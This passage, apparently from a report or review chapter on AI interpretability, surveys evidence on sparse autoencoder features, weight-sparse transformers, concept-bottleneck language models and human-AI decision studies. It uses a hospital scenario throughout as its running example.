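Features can also serve as parts of a new system. A search tool for the hospital might describe each patient note by its active features and return the notes that share the most features with a query. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey covers several projects of this type. In one, Formal and colleagues (2026) built a search model around a fixed SAE dictionary. Another, LangSAE, removes language-related features from the numbers that represent a text, so a German query could more easily find an English note on the same subject. *CLaS-Bench*, by contrast, tries to strengthen this language information.

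According to the survey, suitably trained SAEs can preserve much of the information a search tool needs to match texts. This makes search a more promising use than detecting one known property, because a search tool needs a general description of every text, and no single probe provides one. Good search results would show that the features are useful for building other systems, but not that they explain how the original language model works. Features are also useful in this way in concept-based pretraining, where developers use them to train a new model.

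### Finding what nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for. Suppose the hospital's model occasionally gives strange advice and nobody knows why. Staff could compare the features active in the strange answers with those active in ordinary ones, and might find that a feature for veterinary medicine is more active in the strange ones. They could not have trained a probe for this without first suspecting that veterinary medicine was involved.

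The DeepMind team similarly found that an SAE feature for question marks was among those that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by using punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before their main comparison. The SAE therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, since the probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

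Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors. In one dataset, a feature separated human from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, and more of the AI texts ended with one. Another feature was active on many sentences that contained mistakes but were labelled "grammatical" in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of these sentences, their vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did.

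The researchers then checked whether they could have found the errors without an SAE. An ordinary probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, and when they ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran these checks after features had led them to the problems. Confirming a suspicion with a probe is easier than forming one, so the checks may understate what the features contributed. Features can also separate several patterns that a probe would combine into one score.

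Features can also help when people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. Marks and his colleagues worked with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They found the features related to gender and removed their influence, without using examples labelled by gender. Deleting words such as "she" from the biographies later proved to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive, but thinks the approach could help where no list of words would be enough.

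It is still unclear whether features are better than other ways of forming hypotheses. One reply to Marks notes that some alternatives don't need access to a model's activations and avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE. For example, the hospital could ask another language model to read the strange answers and suggest what they have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and with a direct activation direction to control output. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can reuse its dictionary for many questions, including ones they have not thought of yet.

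## Tests of whether extracted features describe the model

Reading features off a language model leaves its answers unchanged, so an explanation built from them doesn't reduce performance even if it is wrong. For example, a hospital's model might warn a doctor against a prescription while a feature labelled "drug allergy" is strongly active. The obvious explanation is that the model gave the warning because of an allergy, but the label may misdescribe the feature, or the label may be right and the model gave the warning because of the patient's kidneys. The warning is the same in every case, so counting how many warnings are correct can't show which explanation is true.

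Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of success that researchers often run together:

| Outcome | What it would mean for the "drug allergy" feature |
|---|---|
| Recoverability | The model has a direction for drug allergies, and the SAE found it |
| Semantic interpretability | The label predicts which new notes activate the feature and which similar notes do not |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The model uses the feature when it decides whether to warn |
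| Behavioural utility | The feature helps with some task, such as finding notes that mention allergies |

None of these guarantees the others. The comparisons with linear probes tested utility, and a feature can help find notes even if the model doesn't use that feature when writing a warning.

### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can recover known features from artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

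When every direction was equally common, three of the four kinds found almost none of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a feature close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If real SAEs behave the same way, the hospital's dictionary is most likely to lack rare concepts, such as an unusual drug reaction.

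The test may be harder than a real model in one respect, because two random directions in its 100-dimensional artificial space typically overlap by about 10%, far more than in a large language model's activation space. But TopK recovered the equally common directions almost perfectly, so the task was possible for an SAE, and the other three SAEs explained two-thirds of the variance without recovering them. Variance explained is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

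### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used a control. If a test measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, an SAE that cannot learn them should do badly on it. They trained three handicapped versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- In one, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learned.
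- In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)
- In the last, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed the texts that would activate each feature.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four common tests. To score a feature's automatic description, a language model used it to guess which of 100 passages would activate the feature. To score edits, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The paper summarises the results as follows:

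| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of guesses from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The SAE with movable directions did best overall, but it was less random than it sounds and could learn a good deal. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37°. In Gemma 2 2B's activation space, the nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with a given target, but turning it 37° towards the target would raise this to nearly 0.7.

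The SAE with completely fixed directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on edits, so those two tests separate a random dictionary from a trained one. Detection with one feature did not separate them, and in one setting the SAE with fixed directions and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

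### Language models that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. The copies cannot have learned any medicine or grammar. Some had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights, and others had the model's weights from before training.

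A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge where each feature was active. The scores for random copies were close to those for trained models, especially among the larger models. In another control, the researchers replaced every token's starting vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This suggests where the readable features in random models come from. A random network still receives the same vector each time it reads "kidney", so an SAE can find a feature for that word even though the network knows nothing about kidneys. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

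*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "kidney" scores 0 bits. One that responds equally to "kidney", "renal", "dialysis" and "creatinine" scores 2 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random copies it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

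The trained models' features therefore differed from those of the randomised models, but the usual score did not reflect the difference. A high average readability score is not evidence that SAEs have found any learned features, so the hospital would also need to see results for a randomised copy of its model. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

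An SAE starts training with random weights. If training recovers the features that a model really uses, different starting weights should produce much the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

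In a dictionary of about 33,000 features from Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in one of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Two hospitals could therefore extract different readable lists from the same model, much as Breiman's equally accurate formulas differed on which variables matter. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the model's features.

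Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unmatched features matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred either in nearly every SAE (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

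The unstable features occupied a similar region of the activation space in each SAE, so they were not just noise. Two SAEs may divide the same group of related directions differently, and neither division need be one the model itself uses.

The 75% figure and the lower ones come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they do not contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, so the figure for GPT-2 is weak evidence of how much dictionaries with millions of features would overlap. Even a feature that recurs in every dictionary can have the wrong label.

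### Features that stay silent

A feature may have an accurate label and still fail to activate on some inputs the label covers. Suppose one feature means "starts with L" and another means "lion". Both should be active on the word "lion". If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. But the SAE could replace the "lion" direction with one halfway between the two. This single feature, at a strength of √2, reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with L" feature stays inactive on "lion".

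Chanin and five colleagues studied this effect, called *absorption*, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The hospital's model might have a feature for "takes a blood thinner" that responds to every such drug except warfarin, because the warfarin feature already encodes that warfarin is a blood thinner. A search using the blood thinner feature would then miss patients on warfarin, even though the model has that information. Absorption removes information from a named concept, which is the opposite of leakage.

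A related problem is *splitting*, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. To detect it, Chanin and his colleagues trained a classifier on the best feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a concept as split if accuracy jumped when they added a feature. In one dictionary, a second feature markedly improved accuracy for "starts with L" but barely changed it for "starts with N".

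Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. This complicates using a larger dictionary to remove the performance loss from interpretability, because a larger dictionary improves the reconstruction but can make the labels less dependable. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. Removing one part of a split concept can also make the concept look less important to the model than it is.

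### Whether the benchmarks work

Researchers usually compare SAEs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin checked six of its measures by repeating each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training, and, where possible, comparing the scores with the ground truth on artificial data whose 16,384 features were known.

Two of the measures did badly. *Spurious correlation removal* is based on the method Marks and his colleagues used to make a classifier of professions rely less on gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the test's usual setting, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. In *targeted probe perturbation*, researchers remove the features for one class, such as a profession, and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse. When researchers removed 500 features, scores on both tests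 fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

Similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with the measure based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the most reliable of the six. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and could tell them apart with any confidence on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs. A small gain reported for a new design from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

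A test can also be repeatable but too easy. On the artificial data, classifiers using 16 SAE features detected single known features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the scores for descriptions and edits against the truth, because his artificial data contained no language.

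### Edits that work through the wrong route

Editing a feature seems to test faithfulness better than describing it does. If strengthening a "drug allergy" feature makes the model issue a warning, the feature can evidently affect warnings, though the model might not normally use it for that.

Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on activation patching. In patching, researchers store part of a model's activation from one text and insert it while the model processes another. They can also copy only the part that lies along one direction. If the model's answer then changes to fit the first text, they may conclude that the direction carries the relevant information.

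Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which a model represents each text with three numbers. Text A mentions an allergy and text B does not. The model's warning score is the sum of the second and third numbers. The first number also differs between the texts, but later layers do not use it.

| Activation | Ignored by later layers | Normally zero | Normal route | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
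| Text A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Text B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text B after patching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. A's component along it is (1, 1, 0) and B's is zero, so B becomes (1, 1, 0). B's warning score rises from 0 to 1, matching A's. A feature with this direction would distinguish the two texts and control the warning, even though the patch didn't change the third number, which normally controls it. The patch copied a signal from a number that has no effect on the model's output into one that the model doesn't normally use.

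Copying the numbers one at a time reveals the mistake. Copying only the first or only the second from A leaves B's score at 0, while copying only the third raises it to 1. This check is much harder on a real activation, which has thousands of numbers and no label marking the normal route. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer the example as a possibility and do not claim that all SAE features fail this way.

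Removing a feature can also fail to reveal that the model uses it, because another part of the model may carry the same information and leave the output unchanged. A successful edit shows that the hospital can use the feature to control the model, but not why the model issued its original warning.

### Better training

Some of these failures may come from how researchers train SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance.

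Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last step of a network, which turns an activation into a score for each possible output. If this step magnifies one direction 100 times and leaves another unchanged, the same error counts 10,000 times as much in the magnified direction, and an SAE trained on the scores will concentrate on that direction. On artificial data, undoing the magnification before training raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.506 to 0.913. In a separate experiment, where the true features were sparse in the magnified scores themselves, undoing it lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. Whether to undo the magnification therefore depends on how the features arose, which nobody knows for a real language model.

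These results are good evidence that SAEs can recover more than they often do, but weaker evidence that researchers will know when an SAE has succeeded on a real model.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Most descriptions of a feature are based on the texts that activate it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the language model's weights to calculate which next tokens a feature makes more likely. They classed a feature as "semantic" if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its influence was concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 met these criteria.

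They then removed some of these features while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were processing text. This changed the score of the token that each feature should most favour by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing comparable features that had failed the criteria changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. For the features that passed, the description therefore correctly predicts an effect on the model's output, whereas a description based only on activating texts makes no such prediction.

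The figure of a quarter depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, which they took from the median feature of one layer. The other features may still be useful. Some may affect which earlier words the model attends to without favouring any particular next word. A feature for "the patient has stopped taking this drug" might also fail the test, because many differently spelled words can express it.

### What an incomplete description can find

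Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers hope to list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that it will never lie. Their results count against that hope, but an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, as Crook and colleagues argued about saliency maps. Suppose that a feature for the name of a ward activates whenever the hospital's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate. Staff can change the ward's name in the notes and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the model is wrongly relying on the name, even if the feature's label was slightly inaccurate or another SAE would have divided the concept differently.

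Staff learn much less from finding no suspicious feature than from finding one, because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature or a more specific feature may have absorbed it. They would still have to test the model on notes that differ only in the ward's name, the patient's sex or whatever else worries them.

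## Language models trained to be interpretable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models that were trained without regard for interpretability. Developers can instead require a language model to be interpretable during training, as they do for image models with concept bottlenecks. Any performance lost to this constraint is, strictly speaking, lost to interpretability, because the constrained model itself produces the answers.

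An interpretable model may predict worse than an ordinary one trained with the same computing power, or it may need more computing power to predict equally well. Suppose an ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.0 after $1 million of training, while an interpretable one reaches 2.1 for the same money and 2.0 for $10 million. A hospital could then choose between slightly worse summaries at the usual price and equally good summaries at ten times the price. A laboratory that already spends its whole budget on its most capable model would have to accept worse predictions to make that model interpretable. If instead the interpretable model's loss levelled off above 2.0, it could not match the ordinary model on any budget.

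### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained a model's weights, the learned numbers that connect its parts, so that most were zero. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and can help represent many concepts at once. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model has less opportunity to spread a concept across many neurons.

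The researchers trained small transformers on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense, and the researchers reduced the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers limited activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at each point.

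To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. To find it, they trained an on-or-off switch for every node, meaning a single neuron or channel. A node that was off was fixed at its average value. Their measure of interpretability was the number of edges in the circuit, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

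### Closing a string and counting brackets

One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive copied value makes the model close the quotation with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

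The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. That circuit uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 edges.

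The bracket circuit gives the best evidence that such explanations can be right. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. Two brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake. The researchers ran the long-list test on the complete model, so removing nodes did not cause the failure. The failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

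### The price in computing power

Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. The researchers could also change the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights separately:

| Change | Performance | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

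The first row shows a trade-off between performance and interpretability, which in Crook and colleagues' terms is a move along the frontier. The second row shows that developers can improve both, and so move the frontier itself, by building a larger model with the same number of connections. Training then has more places to put those connections.

But the zeros still take up computing time. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The hospital would need the extra computing power for running the model every time it generated a summary. By comparison, GPT-4 with an SAE inserted at one layer took ten times as much computing power to train as a dense model of comparable ability.

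Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put an Nvidia H100's speed at about 989 trillion operations per second for this work and 60 trillion for everything else, which includes computing with scattered nonzero weights. Better software and fixing the many neurons that stop working during training could recover some of the loss. But even a purpose-built chip would need extra space for wiring, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

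The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still mix several concepts, and others carry information in how active they are as well as in whether they are active. More capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. The researchers hope to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them says that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

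### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

A small circuit that does a task well may still work differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

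Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the search had apparently assembled a circuit for something the model had no reason to learn.

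Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. Only the first rule works for "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged". The full model was right on 81% of such same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. But Drori ran the search 100 times on mixed-gender sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

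These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even circuits for choosing "he" or "she" could have around 100 nodes. The 16-fold difference in size is therefore good evidence that a sparse model contains compact ways of doing these tasks, but weaker evidence that it normally uses them. Predicting new mistakes, as the researchers did with brackets, is a much better check of whether it does.

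### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters. They considered all the text a model normally handles instead of choosing specific tasks.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies and calculates

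recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*_intact) / (*L*_removed − *L*_intact).

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3001, which recovers 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else instead should recover almost nothing. If that recovers 0.1, the rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is also 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes the rule "always", which would recover the whole increase without explaining anything.

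The researchers counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule also passed reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one did about six times as well, but over 90% of its nonzero weights still had no robust rule. Some of those weights may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since a rule could check nearby words but not whether a phrase referred to a person. The choice of language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but not the order of the four models.

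A rule specifies when a weight matters but not what it does. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have rules for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. Someone would still have to work out how the model uses that information.

### Bridges to ordinary models

If a sparse model is too expensive to deploy, developers could use it to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected them with *bridges*, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and the output produced by running text partly through one model and partly through the other. In effect, each bridge is an SAE whose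 features are the sparse model's activations.

The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed one channel in the sparse model to the value for a single mark, and translated that change back to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon from other lines, and the dense model's prediction again changed in the expected direction, but less steeply.

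Because the dense model keeps its original weights, this is a post-hoc explanation and does not reduce performance. It may not be faithful, however, since the two models might produce matching activations by different calculations. The researchers call the work preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception, because explaining everything a frontier model does would cost too much.

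### Concept layers for classifying and writing text

Other researchers leave the weights dense and add a layer of named concepts near the output. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this first for classification. They asked ChatGPT for concepts relevant to each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and used a separate program to score how well each training text matched each concept. They then trained a language model to predict these scores, and a linear layer used the predictions to choose a class.

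The table shows the percentage of test texts that each version classified correctly, using a model called RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Concept layer | Concept layer, corrected scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. This conclusion depends on the correction, which sets a concept's training score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. Suppose a negative film review praises the acting. The correction trains the model to treat "great chemistry between actors" as absent, even though the review mentions it. The concept layer therefore learns partly to indicate the class, much as the bird models learned to indicate features typical of a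 species. Without the correction, the loss in performance was about 1 to 5 percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of the loss from classifying a text by the concepts it actually contains.

The concepts still had some of their intended meaning. When the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced", the model's classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model labeled 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price.

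A short list of concepts cannot determine the next word of a text, so Sun and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed units to Llama 3 8B. They trained the side channel to carry no information about the named concepts, so that people could steer the model through those concepts. Setting the "sport" concept high, for example, should make the model write sports news. Across the four datasets, such changes produced the intended kind of text 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 21% to 69% without this training.

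To judge the writing, they had the original Llama 3 8B calculate its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average log loss, so lower is better:

| Dataset | With concept layer | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The concept model did worse on three of the four datasets, and its perplexity on Yelp reviews was almost twice as high. The researchers still call the two models similar, because broken text can score around 500. Perplexity here measures how predictable the generated text is to another model, so it might favour dull text and is only a rough guide to quality. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, so any loss is in quality. The model also gained little interpretability, because it had between two and 14 named concepts and everything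 else passed through the unnamed units.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has tried a much longer list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from the start with a concept layer. The team extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens with them. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one.

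The concept layer sits just before the output, and the score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions. For example, the score for "penicillin" might be 4.4, with 2.1 from a concept for allergies, 1.4 from one for antibiotics and 0.9 from unnamed parts. The doctor could see which concepts raised the word's score and reduce a concept's contribution, but she could not see why the model applied the allergy concept. The concept layer has 4% of the parameters, and the ordinary transformer before it does most of the computation.

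Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size (for example, about 54 if the average were 60). Those models were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so Steerling-8B's lower score could be due to its concept layer, its smaller amount of training, or both.

In a second, more direct test, Guide Labs trained smaller diffusion models and ordinary next-word models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. It reports that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and that its measures of interpretability improved as the models became larger. If this holds, it is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can have a concept layer without performing much worse. But Guide Labs produced all these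 results about its own product and designed the measures of interpretability. Forecasts from the small models also predicted Steerling-8B's loss only to within 0.11, which is about as large as the increases in loss caused by inserting SAEs into several models of similar size. Apart from any effect on performance, the method also required labelling a trillion tokens.

Madsen and colleagues also say that users can correct the model's behaviour by changing its concepts, without retraining it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested such changes on Steerling-8B and other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Overall, it concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly internally.

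### Extracted concepts as a training signal

Concept-based pretraining uses SAE features to train a new model without limiting the model to them. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict both the next word and the features an SAE had extracted from an existing model. Each new model mixed its predicted features into its own activations. The researchers report better results than with ordinary next-word training, and their largest model matched an ordinary one with about a fifth fewer training tokens.

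Here the extracted concepts improved performance. But using fewer tokens does not necessarily reduce the computing power needed, because extracting and predicting the concepts takes extra computation. People can inspect and change the predicted concepts, but the model can also use any other information in its activations, so it is still mostly a black box. Its better performance is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if it had to rely on the readable concepts alone.

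## Studies of people who use or judge explanations

Benchmarks score a model by itself, but in a hospital or a bank a person often makes the final decision after seeing the model's advice. The patient then depends on how often the doctor and the model are right together. For a yes-or-no decision, that share is

*m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *w*),

where *m* is the share of cases the model gets right, *r* the share of its right answers that the doctor accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor accepts.

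Suppose doctors accept 90% of the right answers from either of the hospital's tools. They also accept 60% of the network's wrong answers but only 30% of the score card's, because they can see how the card added up the points. For 1,000 patients, the network gives 870 right answers and the score card 840, but doctors make 835 right decisions with the network and 868 with the score card. Fazelpour argues more generally that giving up some accuracy in the model need not make decisions less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, stress that a person working with an AI system has to know when it errs. The hospital example assumes that readability helps doctors reject wrong answers, which researchers have tested in experiments.

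### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than people or the AI alone, whichever did better. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. But the same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the experiments used older kinds of AI: the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the two.

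The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This is the most favourable recent evidence for explanations, and it differs from the 2024 results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that explanations did not significantly improve decisions in the 2024 analysis. One possible reason is that a chatbot's explanation may contain facts or reasoning steps the person lacked, while older systems often only highlighted words or listed variables.

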